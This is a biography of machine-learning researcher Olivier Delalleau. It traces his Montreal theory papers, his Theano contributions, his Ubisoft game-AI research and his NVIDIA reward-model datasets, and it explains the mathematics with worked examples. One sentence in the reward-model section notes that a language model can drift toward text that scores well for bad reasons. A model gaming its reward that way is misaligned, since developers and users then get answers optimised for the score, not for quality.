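# Olivier Delalleau: a professional biography, from Yoshua Bengio's Montreal lab to alignment research at NVIDIA

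## Career outline and basic concepts

Olivier Delalleau is a machine-learning researcher who has been publishing for more than twenty years. His earliest publications came from Yoshua Bengio's group at the Université de Montréal, one of the places where modern neural-network research developed. His most recent come from NVIDIA, the American chip maker, which also trains and releases language models. In between, he completed a doctorate, did research for the video-game publisher Ubisoft and worked at Facebook's AI laboratory.

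The NVIDIA work matters mostly because of what it made public. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers roughly as a human judge would, and developers use those scores to train the language model. Building a good one takes many human judgements, which the leading companies keep private. Wang, Dong and colleagues, with Delalleau third of nine authors, made this case in *HelpSteer2* (2024), which presented a dataset of such judgements. They pointed out that neither closed models such as GPT and Claude nor downloadable ones such as Llama and Qwen came with their alignment data. Academics liked datasets labelled by GPT-4, they wrote, but those carried legal risks for companies, and the datasets that companies could safely use, including the team's own first HelpSteer, were weaker. The team was arguing for its own dataset, but the newsletter Interconnects, which is independent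 of NVIDIA, also lists HelpSteer2 as a key dataset in its timeline of the company's open models.

"Alignment" in these papers means training a language model so that its responses match human preferences. The word is also used for the broader problem of keeping advanced AI safe.

### Dates and employers

The dates below come mostly from publications, so they show when work appeared, not when a job began or ended. The main list is *Olivier Delalleau*, his page in the computer-science bibliography dblp. It covers publications up to October 2025 but doesn't give affiliations, which have to come from other sources.

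- 2003: the first listed paper, on extending several data-mapping methods to new data points. Bengio is first author and Delalleau fourth of six.
- 2012: the doctoral thesis. Mila's *Olivier Delalleau*, a profile page at the Quebec AI institute that grew out of Bengio's group, has Delalleau among the alumni.
- 2012 and 2013: two papers with Bengio on matchmaking in video games, which means choosing who plays with and against whom. Ubisoft had created a research chair with Bengio in 2011, according to MUTEK's *Yves Jacquier*, a festival biography of the Ubisoft manager who designed the company's academic research strategy.
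- 2017 to 2019: talks as a contributor to Ubisoft La Forge, the applied research lab that the company founded in 2016, and in December 2019 a paper on training game characters.
- October 2020: a paper from Facebook AI Research in Montreal.
- June 2023: a paper from Meta, as Facebook's parent company had by then renamed itself.
- November 2023 onwards: the HelpSteer datasets and the reward models at NVIDIA.

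The Facebook and Meta entries are based on the title pages of two papers. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues, 2020) lists Delalleau at Facebook AI Research in Montreal, with a company e-mail address. *IQL-TD-MPC* (Chitnis, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the affiliation as "Meta AI, FAIR", the laboratory's later name. All six co-authors of the second paper have Meta e-mail addresses, but Delalleau has a personal one. Delalleau may have already left, or been about to leave, when the paper came out. That would fit the first NVIDIA paper five months later, but an e-mail address is weak evidence of a departure. The two papers show a connection in 2020 and 2023 but not continuous employment between those dates, and dblp lists no publications for 2021 or 2022.

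The evidence for Delalleau's affiliation with NVIDIA is better. The title page of *HelpSteer2* lists Wang and eight colleagues, including Delalleau, under a single affiliation, NVIDIA. Seven of the nine also co-wrote the first HelpSteer paper, from November 2023. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) again lists Delalleau at NVIDIA, using a numbered mark to distinguish the company's staff from an intern's university. More minor evidence comes from his account page, *Olivier Delalleau*, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. It records an update to NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset from about spring 2025.

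Delalleau's current employer is less certain, but as of late 2026 it is most likely NVIDIA. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the December white paper on a family of language models, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report NVIDIA published in October, both list Delalleau as a contributor. These lists credit work on a project and can include people who have since left, so they don't confirm current employment.

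LLMpeople's directory entry *Olivier Delalleau*, last reviewed in March 2026, instead lists Delalleau as a research scientist at Cohere, the Canadian language-model company. The only report it cites is *Command A* (2025), Cohere's account of how it built the model of that name. Delalleau appears in neither the report's full author list nor its acknowledgements. The acknowledgements do thank an Olivier Pietquin, so the directory may have confused two people with the same first name, but that is a guess. Since the report does not support the entry, and NVIDIA papers appeared under Delalleau's name throughout 2025, there is no good reason to accept the Cohere affiliation.

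General searches under Delalleau's name turn up no talk, interview or post about AI risk, safety or governance.

### What author order shows

Nearly all of this work has several authors, so credit for each paper has to be judged partly from the order of their names. In machine learning, the first author usually did the most work and the last author usually supervised it, while the contributions of those in between range from very small to substantial. Delalleau's own publication list includes clear exceptions to this custom.

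Delalleau is listed first on six works in dblp: one each from 2005, 2006, 2011 and 2019, and two from 2012. The 2005 paper lists Delalleau, Bengio and Le Roux in that order. Alphabetical order would have put Bengio first, so someone chose to put Delalleau there. Another paper from the same year lists Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, an order that could reflect either contribution or the alphabet.

Last place in an author list is harder to interpret. In 2010 Delalleau was last of five on a paper about training a type of neural network, listed after Bengio and another established researcher, Pascal Vincent. Delalleau had not yet finished the doctorate, so last place can hardly have meant supervision. Delalleau is also last of seven on the June 2023 paper by Chitnis and colleagues, where only the first two authors are marked as equal contributors, and last of six on an October 2025 reward-model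 paper whose first author is Yizhu Jiao. A senior role is plausible by then, but this is an inference from the custom of listing senior authors last, since position alone doesn't show who had the idea or wrote the code.

Very long author lists give even less information about each person's contribution. The 2016 paper on Theano, a programming tool for neural networks, lists more than a hundred authors in alphabetical order, and NVIDIA's 2024 report on its Nemotron-4 model follows the same practice. A name in such a list shows that the person took part, but finding out how much they did requires another record, such as a contribution statement or the history of the code.

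dblp's list of Delalleau's papers, which runs to October 2025, has none after 2019 with him as first author. The NVIDIA results are the work of teams, and Zhilin Wang is first author on most of the HelpSteer papers.

### Concepts for the Montreal papers

Semi-supervised learning means learning from a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Suppose a biologist has measured 200 fish of two species but has identified only two of them, a 12 cm fish of species A and a 30 cm fish of species B. Based on those two alone, the natural dividing line is halfway between them, at 21 cm, so a 23 cm fish counts as species B. But if the other 198 lengths form two clumps, one from 8 to 24 cm and the other from 28 to 36 cm, the gap between the clumps is a better place for the line, and the 23 cm fish moves to species A. This assumes that the boundary between the species runs through the gap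 and not through a clump. If the assumption is false, the unlabelled data can make the result worse.

Depth is the number of successive layers of computation in a network. In Delalleau's papers, a shallow network has one hidden layer, between the input and the output. Depth might help with a task such as telling whether an odd number of eight light switches are on. A deep network can compare the switches in pairs to see whether they differ, then compare the four answers in pairs, then compare the remaining two. This takes three layers and seven comparisons. A shallow network can use a single layer of detectors, one for each of the 128 exact patterns with an odd number on. For sixteen switches, these methods take 15 comparisons and 32,768 detectors respectively.

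The example somewhat understates what shallow networks can do. With units that can count how many switches are on, a network with one hidden layer can solve the same problem using far fewer than 128 units. A proof that deep networks need fewer units therefore always applies to a particular kind of unit and a particular family of functions, and may not hold for others.

### Concepts for the games and NVIDIA papers

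Reinforcement learning is training a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The rule that the system follows for choosing actions is its policy. Chitnis and colleagues state the standard goal, which is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the system takes, and $R$ is the reward for taking it. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, since chance may affect what happens.

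Suppose a game character can pick up a coin worth 1 point immediately or walk three more steps to a chest worth 10 points. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the chest is worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$, so the best policy is to walk to the chest. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the chest is worth only 0.64, so the best policy is to take the coin. The designer's choice of $\gamma$ changes the best policy even though the game stays the same. Much of the practical difficulty of reinforcement learning lies in choices like this one.

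A language model's action is its response, and no game engine scores it. Preference data are used instead. They record which of two responses to the same prompt people judged better, and sometimes by how much. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation, suitable for a six-year-old, of why the sky is blue. Response A describes sunlight bouncing around in the air, and response B gives the equation for scattering. An annotator marks A as better, or perhaps much better. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's mark make up one item of preference data.

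A reward model learns from many such items to score responses that no annotator has seen. Wang and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe two common ways to train one. The first is the Bradley-Terry style, after a statistical model of paired contests. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and the chance that people prefer A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

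If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73 per cent. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same answer, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the annotators' choices. The second way is the regression style, in which annotators rate each response separately, say 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the model learns to predict the rating. The two styles need data in different formats, so, according to the 2024 paper, public datasets offered no fair comparison between them and developers had little evidence for choosing one.

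Once trained, the reward model can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers rarely chase the score alone, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people think and a language model can drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons. The *Command A* report gives the usual remedy as a formula, in which training maximises the average of

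$$R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities $\pi$ move away from those of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

Reward models also have problems. Cohere's team found that theirs tended to memorise the training data and that performance collapsed on a second pass through the same examples.

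NVIDIA still uses this kind of training. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a November report on a small model for voice assistants and game characters, describes a mix of reinforcement learning from human feedback and from automatically checkable tasks. The model's answers grew considerably longer during training, so the team increased the length penalties in the part that used a reward model and switched off a filter for overlong responses in the other parts. Alternately tightening and relaxing these controls worked best, improving accuracy while keeping the answers short.

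## The Montreal papers and Theano, 2003–2016

Delalleau's 2012 doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal is titled *Apprentissage machine efficace : théorie et pratique* ("Efficient machine learning: theory and practice"). It distinguishes computational efficiency (how much time and memory a learning program uses) from statistical efficiency (how many examples it needs to learn a task). A program can have one without the other, for instance if it runs in seconds but needs a million examples.

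Most of the Montreal work fits into this scheme, including smaller papers on spectral embedding (mapping data into fewer dimensions), decision trees and contrastive divergence (a shortcut for training some neural networks), and a thesis chapter on matchmaking in video games.

### Spreading a few labels over many points

Delalleau, Bengio and Le Roux (2005), in *Efficient Non-Parametric Function Induction in Semi-Supervised Learning*, worked on computational efficiency. They started from existing methods that spread labels from a few labelled points to similar unlabelled ones, and showed that these methods minimise a common cost:

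$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{l}(\hat y_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(\hat y_i - \hat y_j)^2 + \mu\epsilon\sum_{i}\hat y_i^2.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the estimated label of point $i$, a number whose sign gives the class. The $l$ labelled points have known labels $y_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $W_{ij}$ is the similarity between points $i$ and $j$. The cost rises when an estimate disagrees with a known label or when similar points get different estimates. The final term pulls every estimate slightly towards zero. The constants $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ set the relative weights of the terms.

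Suppose four fish measure 12, 17, 22 and 30 cm. A biologist has identified the shortest as species A ($+1$) and the longest as species B ($-1$). Let the similarity be 1 for fish up to 5 cm apart, 0.25 for fish between 5 and 8 cm apart (8 included), and 0 beyond that. To keep the arithmetic short, fix the two known labels and set $\epsilon$ to 0. The cost is then lowest when each unidentified fish has the weighted average of its neighbours' labels:

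$$\hat y_{17} = \frac{1 + \hat y_{22}}{2}, \qquad \hat y_{22} = \frac{\hat y_{17} - 0.25}{1.25}.$$

The solution is $\hat y_{17} = 2/3$ and $\hat y_{22} = 1/3$, so both fish go to species A. The 22 cm fish is closer in length to the known species B fish than to the known species A fish, but the 17 cm fish links it to A.

The earlier methods labelled only the points they started with. If the biologist then caught another fish, the program had to solve the whole system again, which can take on the order of $n^3$ steps for $n$ points. Delalleau and colleagues instead kept the existing estimates fixed and minimised the cost for the new point $x$ alone. This gives a weighted average:

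$$\hat y(x) = \frac{\sum_j W(x,x_j)\,\hat y_j}{\sum_j W(x,x_j) + \epsilon}.$$

A new 24 cm fish has similarity 1 to the 22 cm fish and 0.25 to both the 17 cm and 30 cm fish. Its label is $(1/3 + 0.25 \times 2/3 - 0.25)/1.5$, or about 0.17, so it also goes to species A. The calculation takes one pass through the stored points.

The same formula speeds up the original training. The program picks a subset of $m$ points, treats only their labels as unknowns, and writes every other label as a weighted average of those. This reduces the work from about $n^3$ steps to about $m^2n$, or about 400-fold for 10,000 points and a subset of 500. The result is an approximation because the other labels can no longer adjust independently, and it will be poor for any cluster of data that the subset misses entirely.

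Delalleau probably did much of this work. A 2004 working paper with the same title lists Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux alphabetically, but Delalleau was first author when the paper appeared at a workshop in January 2005. According to dblp, he is also first author of the chapter on large-scale algorithms in a 2006 book on semi-supervised learning, while Bengio is first author of the chapter on label propagation.

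### Why local similarity needs so many examples

Faster computation doesn't reduce the number of labels these methods need. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux proved that label spreading can't produce more regions than there are labelled examples, where a region is a connected group of points with the same estimated class. If a region had no labelled point, setting all its estimates to zero would lower the objective the method minimizes, so the estimates couldn't have been optimal. Two identified fish can therefore never produce an A–B–A pattern, however many unidentified fish the biologist adds. The proof covers similarity measures that are zero for distant pairs. The three researchers only conjectured that the limit holds for measures that fade gradually with distance.

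Most of the paper is about kernel machines. A kernel machine is a predictor that adds up weighted similarities between a new input and stored training examples:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i K(x,x_i), \qquad K(u,v) = e^{-\|u-v\|^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The similarity $K$ shown here is the Gaussian kernel, a bump around each training example $x_i$ with a width set by $\sigma$. Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. Support vector machines, among the most popular learning methods of the time, have this form.

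Statisticians already knew that related methods work poorly when the input has many dimensions. A wide bump blurs the detail of the function, while a narrow one covers too few examples to average out the noise. Even with the best width, a task that needs $n_1$ examples in one dimension needs on the order of $n_1^{(4+d)/5}$ in $d$ dimensions. If 100 examples are enough in one dimension, the formula gives 10,000 in six dimensions and 100 million in sixteen.

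Bengio and colleagues argued that the number of variations in the target function matters too. They used Schmitt's earlier theorem that a sum of $k$ Gaussian bumps on a line crosses zero at most $2k$ times. A classifier that has to switch its answer 1,000 times along some straight line therefore needs at least 500 bumps. Each bump belongs to a training example, so the classifier also needs at least 500 examples, even in one dimension.

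The light-switch problem, known as parity, is a more extreme case. Flipping any one switch changes the answer, so the patterns most similar to a given pattern all have the opposite label. For $d$ switches, the authors proved that a Gaussian kernel machine with its bumps centered on switch patterns needs at least $2^{d-1}$ bumps to get every pattern right, or 524,288 for twenty switches.

The proof first leaves out the constant $b$. It works up from one switch to $d$, splitting the patterns at each stage by whether the last switch is on or off, and shows that the weight of every bump must have the same sign as the correct answer for its pattern. No weight can then be zero, so the machine needs all $2^d$ bumps. Putting $b$ back saves at most half of them. A machine can reach this minimum of $2^{d-1}$ with a negative constant and a positive bump on every pattern that has an even number of switches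 on.

The result depends on centring every Gaussian bump on a training example, not on the Gaussian shape itself. In a longer technical report, *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux showed that $d+1$ Gaussians are enough if their centres can be anywhere. For twenty switches, that means 21 instead of 524,288. A method that can learn where to place its units may therefore avoid needing so many.

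The authors acknowledged that parity is a toy problem, but replied that a smooth function of the sum of the inputs can rise and fall in the same way, so the difficulty isn't confined to binary inputs. They also answered the objection that learning such a rapidly varying function requires detailed prior knowledge. A sine wave can have any number of oscillations and still take one short line of code, so a learner that favors functions with short programs could find it from few examples. They offered this as an illustration without proposing such a learner, and they ran no experiments to measure how much real tasks resemble parity.

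Bengio was still using the argument in 2015. His lecture slides, *Progress in Deep Learning Theory*, describe the problem as "Not Dimensionality so much as Number of Variations" and credit Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux.

### What depth can save

A kernel machine is also a shallow model, with one layer of comparisons followed by a sum. In *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks* (2011), Delalleau and Bengio asked how much smaller a model could be if it had more layers. They cared about size partly because small networks use less memory and run faster, and partly because they expected a smaller network to generalise better from the same data. Depth might therefore improve both kinds of efficiency discussed in the thesis.

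Theorists had known since the 1980s that computing parity takes exponentially many gates in a two-layer logic circuit. But that result applied only to true and false values, and neural networks mostly compute with continuous numbers. In 2009 Bengio suggested, without a formal statement or proof, that some polynomials would take much less computation with a deep network of sums and products than with a shallow one. The 2011 paper, with Delalleau as first author, provided a proof.

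In a sum-product network, each unit either multiplies its inputs or sums them using strictly positive weights. Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos had introduced these networks earlier that year for probability calculations and experimented with more than 30 hidden layers, when three to five was usual.

The first family of functions in the paper comes from networks that alternate between multiplying and adding, always in pairs. With 16 inputs, the network multiplies neighbouring inputs to get eight products, adds these in pairs to get four sums, multiplies the sums in pairs, and adds the last two results. If all the weights are 1, the output is

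$$(x_1x_2+x_3x_4)(x_5x_6+x_7x_8)+(x_9x_{10}+x_{11}x_{12})(x_{13}x_{14}+x_{15}x_{16}).$$

This takes $8+4+2+1 = 15$ units, including the output. In general, a network with $n$ inputs, where $n$ is a power of 4, takes $n-1$ units.

The proof counts the distinct products left after multiplying out all the brackets. Each layer of multiplication squares the number of products per unit, and each layer of addition doubles it. Nothing cancels, because the weights are positive and the two inputs to a unit never share a variable. With 16 inputs, the count goes 1, 2, 4, 8 from layer to layer, and with $n$ inputs the final count is $2^{\sqrt n-1}$.

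Delalleau and Bengio then showed that a shallow network can compute such a function only by taking products in its hidden layer and adding them at the output.

- Suppose the output unit multiplied instead. Its result would split into two factors, and $x_1$ would have to appear in at least one of them, say the left one. In the function itself, no product mixes variables from the first half of the inputs with variables from the second half. The right factor therefore can't contain any second-half variable, so $x_n$ must be in the left factor too. By the same reasoning, the right factor can't contain any first-half variable either. That leaves it with no variables at all, which is a contradiction.
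- Suppose a hidden unit added instead. The output, which is also a sum, would then contain a single variable standing alone, but every term of the function multiplies several variables together.

Each hidden unit can therefore contribute only one product, and the shallow network needs at least $2^{\sqrt n-1}$ of them.

| Inputs | Units in the deep network | Hidden units in the shallow network, at least |
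|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 8 |
| 64 | 63 | 128 |
| 256 | 255 | 32,768 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 2,147,483,648 |

At 16 inputs the shallow network is actually smaller. Depth begins to pay at 64, and the gap then widens very quickly.

This proof requires either positive weights or a shallow network that sums products. The paper's second family of networks removes both conditions. These networks also alternate sums and products, but each unit takes input from all but one unit in the previous layer, and the depth can grow without adding inputs. With 11 inputs and six hidden layers, the deep network has 67 units. Multiplying out its function gives every possible product of total degree 1,000, and a shallow network needs at least 1,000 hidden units to compute the same function.

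Delalleau and Bengio built both families to make the point, and the theorem doesn't show how common such functions are in practice. They also stated that they hadn't addressed learning, so training might not find a compact deep network even if one exists. Their proofs don't carry over directly to inputs limited to 0 and 1, because $x$ and $x^2$ are then equal and different polynomials can give identical outputs. They also left open whether a much smaller shallow network could approximate the function.

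In 2014, groups led by Razvan Pascanu and Guido Montúfar extended the case for depth to networks of rectifier units, which are widely used. They showed that deep rectifier networks can divide the input space into far more linear pieces than shallow ones of the same size.

Depth has less of an advantage when an approximation is enough. For homogeneous density mixtures, a class of probability models closely related to sum-product networks, the exponential gap between deep and shallow models holds for exact representation, but a combination of about $1/\epsilon^2$ shallow models can come within an error of $\epsilon$. So the 2011 theorem is sound, but its enormous numbers come partly from requiring an exact match. Theorists have also found tasks that a network with local connections can learn in reasonable time and a fully connected one can't. This supports building the right structure into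 a network, which isn't quite the same as making it deeper.

Bengio and Delalleau also wrote a survey that year, *On the Expressive Power of Deep Architectures*, which reviewed the theoretical reasons for using deep networks and their practical successes. Two conferences published it, one of them on a single page, so dblp has two entries for it. Bengio's 2015 slides list "Bengio & Delalleau 2011" among the theorems on depth. That name order matches the survey, but the new proof is in the paper that Delalleau led.

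### Theano

Theano, a free Python library in use from 2007, was the Montreal group's main practical contribution to computational efficiency. It turned mathematical formulas into fast programs, and researchers used it mostly for neural networks.

Theano users first described a whole calculation in symbols, such as the squared error $(wx-y)^2$ of a prediction $wx$, whereas an ordinary Python program calculates each step as it reaches it. Theano stored the calculation as a graph of operations and, before receiving any numbers, could apply the rules of calculus to get the derivative with respect to $w$, which is $2x(wx-y)$. Training uses this derivative to adjust $w$, and working it out by hand for a large network is slow and error-prone.

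Theano also rewrote formulas to make them faster or more accurate. Its project page gives the example of $\log(1+x)$ for very small $x$. If $x$ is $10^{-20}$, a computer using standard precision rounds $1+x$ to exactly 1 and returns 0 instead of about $10^{-20}$. Theano could detect the expression and substitute a more accurate calculation.

Finally, it generated code in C, which runs much faster than Python, or code for a graphics processor. The user didn't have to write separate programs for the two kinds of hardware. The project's own early feature list advertised speeds on a graphics processor up to 140 times those on an ordinary processor, though only for 32-bit numbers.

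Delalleau clearly contributed to Theano, but how much is hard to measure. The paper by the Theano Development Team (2016) names too many people to help much. It lists Delalleau at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, Mila's earlier name, four years after the doctorate ended, though the affiliation may simply record where Delalleau did the work. A software citation, *Theano* (Bergstra, Breuleux and colleagues, 2010), lists only ten people, with Delalleau ninth and Bengio last. This places Delalleau in the early core group, though probably not as one of its leaders.

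The announcement of Theano 0.5rc2, a test version, credits Frédéric Bastien and Delalleau with changing the default behaviour of functions such as `max` and `min`. These functions now searched a whole table of numbers unless the user chose a direction, as in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. For a table with rows (1, 5) and (7, 2), `max` would return 7. The change could alter the results of existing programs, and Theano had displayed warnings about the old behaviour since November 2010. Notes for a later version, following the October 2012 test release, list "Olivier D." among seven people thanked for better documentation and error messages. Delalleau is the only Olivier D. among the 2016 authors.

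These credits are for maintenance that made the library more predictable and easier to use. They don't show Delalleau designing the compiler or the system for computing derivatives, but they are only samples from a long project, and the full history of the code would be a better guide to his work.

In September 2017 Mila told users that it would stop developing Theano after version 1.0 and provide minimal maintenance for another year. By then researchers had other free tools backed by large companies, including Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. The final major version was released on 16 November, and *Announcing Theano 1.0.0* (Bocco, 2017) listed the end of development first among its highlights. A maintenance release followed in May 2018. Developers of the statistics library PyMC later took up the code, which continues as PyTensor.

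## Research for video games and on planning, 2012–2023

Delalleau's games research began at the Université de Montréal, where Bengio held the Ubisoft research chair. The two matchmaking papers used data from beta tests of Ghost Recon Online, a Ubisoft shooter in which teams of players fight each other.

### Matching players by more than skill

Matchmaking systems usually reduce each player to one skill number and look for teams with similar totals. This ignores how well teammates' abilities combine. In Ghost Recon Online, one class of soldier could locate enemies, another could charge at them behind a shield, and a third could protect teammates. Suppose two teams of three have the same total rating, but one has a soldier of each class and the other has three of the same class. The system would treat the match as even, although the mixed team may win most of the time.

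In *Beyond Skill Rating*, Delalleau, Contal and colleagues (2012) trained neural networks to predict how balanced a match would be and how much the players would enjoy it. The networks used a profile of each player that included behaviour and personal preferences as well as skill. Using this extra information could produce more balanced matches than using skill alone.

The result on enjoyment is weaker. The researchers wanted to survey players inside the game but had no survey data yet, so they scored enjoyment using rules of thumb written for this game. If one such rule gave snipers a high score for any match with many long-range shots, a network could learn to predict that score very accurately even if snipers found those matches dull. The experiment shows that networks could predict the researchers' own formula, but nobody had checked that formula against what players thought.

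*Competitive Balance in Team Sports Games* (2020), a later paper from the game publisher Electronic Arts, supports the part about balance. It reports that nonlinear models using player and team features predict winners significantly better than skill totals do. But in the paper's tests, a linear model with carefully chosen features did almost as well as a neural network, so the player and team features may matter more than the network, at least in sports games.

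### Judging a new matchmaker by old matches

A company would like to know whether a new matchmaker is better before trying it on real players, but its records only cover matches that the old matchmaker chose. *Stacked calibration of off-policy policy evaluation for video game matchmaking* (Laufer, Ferrari and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem for a system that builds teams by adding one waiting player at a time.

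The usual solution is to reweight the records. Suppose the old matchmaker randomly put friends on the same team 20 per cent of the time, and the new one would do so 80 per cent of the time. An analyst can count each recorded match with friends together as four matches, and each match with friends apart as a quarter of a match. But Ubisoft's old matchmaker didn't assign teams at random, and the researchers didn't know its exact rules, so they couldn't calculate the weights. If it never put friends together, the records would also contain no such matches to reweight.

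They could instead train a model to predict balance and use it to score the new matchmaker's choices, but this gave biased results when the matchmaker and the model were built from the same data. Suppose, for example, that every possible match has a true balance of 0.6, but the model's estimate is 0.5 or 0.7 with equal chance. A matchmaker that picks the match with the higher estimate from two options will get a 0.7 three times out of four, so its average estimated balance is 0.65. With ten options, the average is almost 0.7. The true balance is still 0.6, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from picking matches whose balance the model overestimates.

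Laufer and colleagues corrected the estimates with a procedure similar to stacked regression, which adjusts a model's predictions using examples left out of its training. In the example above, left-out matches estimated at 0.7 would have a true balance of 0.6, so the correction would lower 0.7 to 0.6. In the team's experiments, this calibration removed most of the bias. It can't be relied on for kinds of match that the old system never made, because there is nothing to compare the predictions with.

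Delalleau led the 2012 paper but probably had a smaller part in this one, for which dblp lists Eric Thibodeau-Laufer first and Delalleau fourth of five authors. The work also appears in Thibodeau-Laufer's 2013 master's thesis, *Algorithmes d’apprentissage profonds supervisés et non-supervisés*, which compares deep networks with other ways of predicting balance and tests the resulting matchmakers in simulation.

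There is no good evidence that Ubisoft put the neural networks into the finished game. GamingBolt's *Tom Clancy’s Ghost Recon* (2014) reported that the game, by then renamed Ghost Recon: Phantoms, would launch with new matchmaking based on skill and equipment. That fits the argument for considering more than skill, but a simple formula could also match players on skill and equipment.

### Buttons and steering in one policy

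By 2017 Delalleau was giving talks for Ubisoft La Forge, the company's research lab, on training game characters with reinforcement learning. The main publication from this period is *Discrete and Continuous Action Representation for Practical RL in Video Games* (Delalleau, Peter and colleagues, 2019). Delalleau and Maxim Peter contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. Delalleau had already moved to Facebook when the paper came out.

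Famous game-playing systems such as AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, had used far more computing power than a game studio normally has. Delalleau and colleagues designed for tighter limits:

- Commercial games produce training experience slowly, so they chose a method that can learn repeatedly from stored experience.
- A character has to decide quickly while the game is running, so they kept to relatively small networks.
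- The network receives a list of numbers describing the situation and doesn't have to interpret the picture on the screen.

Controllers were another difficulty because they combine sticks, which give a continuous range of values, with buttons, which are either pressed or not. Most reinforcement-learning methods handled only one kind of action. A programmer could divide the continuous actions into steps, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With 11 levels of steering, 11 of acceleration and a handbrake that is on or off, a car has 242 possible actions, even though the steering is still coarse.

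The team adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm from the University of California, Berkeley. SAC trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much future reward those actions will bring. It also adds a bonus of $\alpha\mathcal{H}$ to the reward at each step to encourage the system to keep trying different actions. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy $\pi$ is in the current situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus.

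For a continuous action such as steering, SAC's actor outputs the average and spread of a distribution. The program draws a random value from it and squeezes that value into the permitted range. In the new version, Hybrid SAC, the actor also outputs a probability for each discrete choice, such as handbrake on or off. The critic takes the situation and the continuous values and estimates the future reward for each discrete choice. If it estimates 8 points with the handbrake on and 5 with it off, training makes the actor more likely to use the handbrake.

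The two kinds of action need separate bonuses, because otherwise one could swamp the other:

$$\alpha^d H(\pi(a^d|s)) + \alpha^c\sum_{a^d}\pi(a^d|s)\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(a^c|s,a^d)).$$

Here $a^d$ is the discrete action and $a^c$ the continuous one. The researchers noticed a weakness in this formula during testing. If a character leaps only 1 per cent of the time, the bonus for trying different leap distances has only 1 per cent of its normal weight, so the character may stop exploring them. An early variant that avoided this looked promising, but the researchers hadn't studied it enough to report its performance.

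Much of the paper is practical advice on representing actions. Four buttons can be represented as one choice among 16 combinations or as four separate on-off choices. Separate choices need fewer parameters, but make it harder to learn moves that require pressing buttons together. The advice is to start with separate actions and link them only where necessary. Sometimes changing the coordinates removes the need to link them. A character in a diagonal corridor has to coordinate its sideways and forward acceleration to avoid the walls, but if the axes turn with the character, it can explore different speeds while going straight ahead.

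### Benchmarks and the driving test

The team compared Hybrid SAC with MP-DQN, a leading method for actions that combine a discrete choice with continuous settings. They tested both on a simple platform game and two football games, with 30 training runs per method. The platform score is the average reward, and the football scores are the proportion of attempts that ended in a goal.

| Task | Hybrid SAC | MP-DQN |
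|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Goal | 0.728 | 0.789 |
| Half Field Offense | 0.639 | 0.913 |

The paper calls Hybrid SAC competitive with the state of the art, which is fair for the first two tasks but generous for the third, Half Field Offense. There, MP-DQN also learned from the total reward that followed each action, a technique the team hadn't added to Hybrid SAC. Without it, MP-DQN scored 0.509, below Hybrid SAC's 0.639. This doesn't show that Hybrid SAC is better on equal terms, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the reduced version of MP-DQN kept settings chosen for the full method.

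In the test in a commercial Ubisoft game, Hybrid SAC controlled a car's steering, acceleration and handbrake to follow a set path as fast as possible. It succeeded in an environment it hadn't seen in training, and the handbrake was important for staying on the road at high speed. The researchers published a video but no lap times, and they didn't compare the car with human players or the game's existing computer drivers. They also didn't name the game. In *Ubisoft uses AI to teach a car to drive itself*, GamesBeat guessed that it was The Crew or The Crew 2. The system was a working prototype, and nothing in the paper indicates that players ever raced against it.

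Standard SAC gives continuous actions a distribution with a single peak, which is awkward when a car could avoid an obstacle by turning either left or right. The team also tried, unsuccessfully, to address this by adding normalizing flows, which reshape a simple distribution into a more complex one. On three simulated robot tasks, small networks with flows performed about as well as larger ones early in training, but the advantage didn't reliably last.

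The team suspected SAC's training objective, which penalises the difference between the policy $\pi$ and a target distribution $p$ by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose the target gives left and right 49.5 per cent each and straight ahead 1 per cent. Always turning left has a penalty of 0.70, while choosing equally among all three has a penalty of 0.91, so ignoring one good option is penalised less than sometimes hitting the obstacle. Swapping $\pi$ and $p$ in the formula reduces the penalty for the equal choice to 0.36 and makes the penalty for always turning left infinite. In a small experiment, the policy with flows settled on one peak under SAC's objective but matched the whole target better under the reversed one. However, the reversed objective made full training too unstable, so the team could not solve the problem, although it had a plausible explanation.

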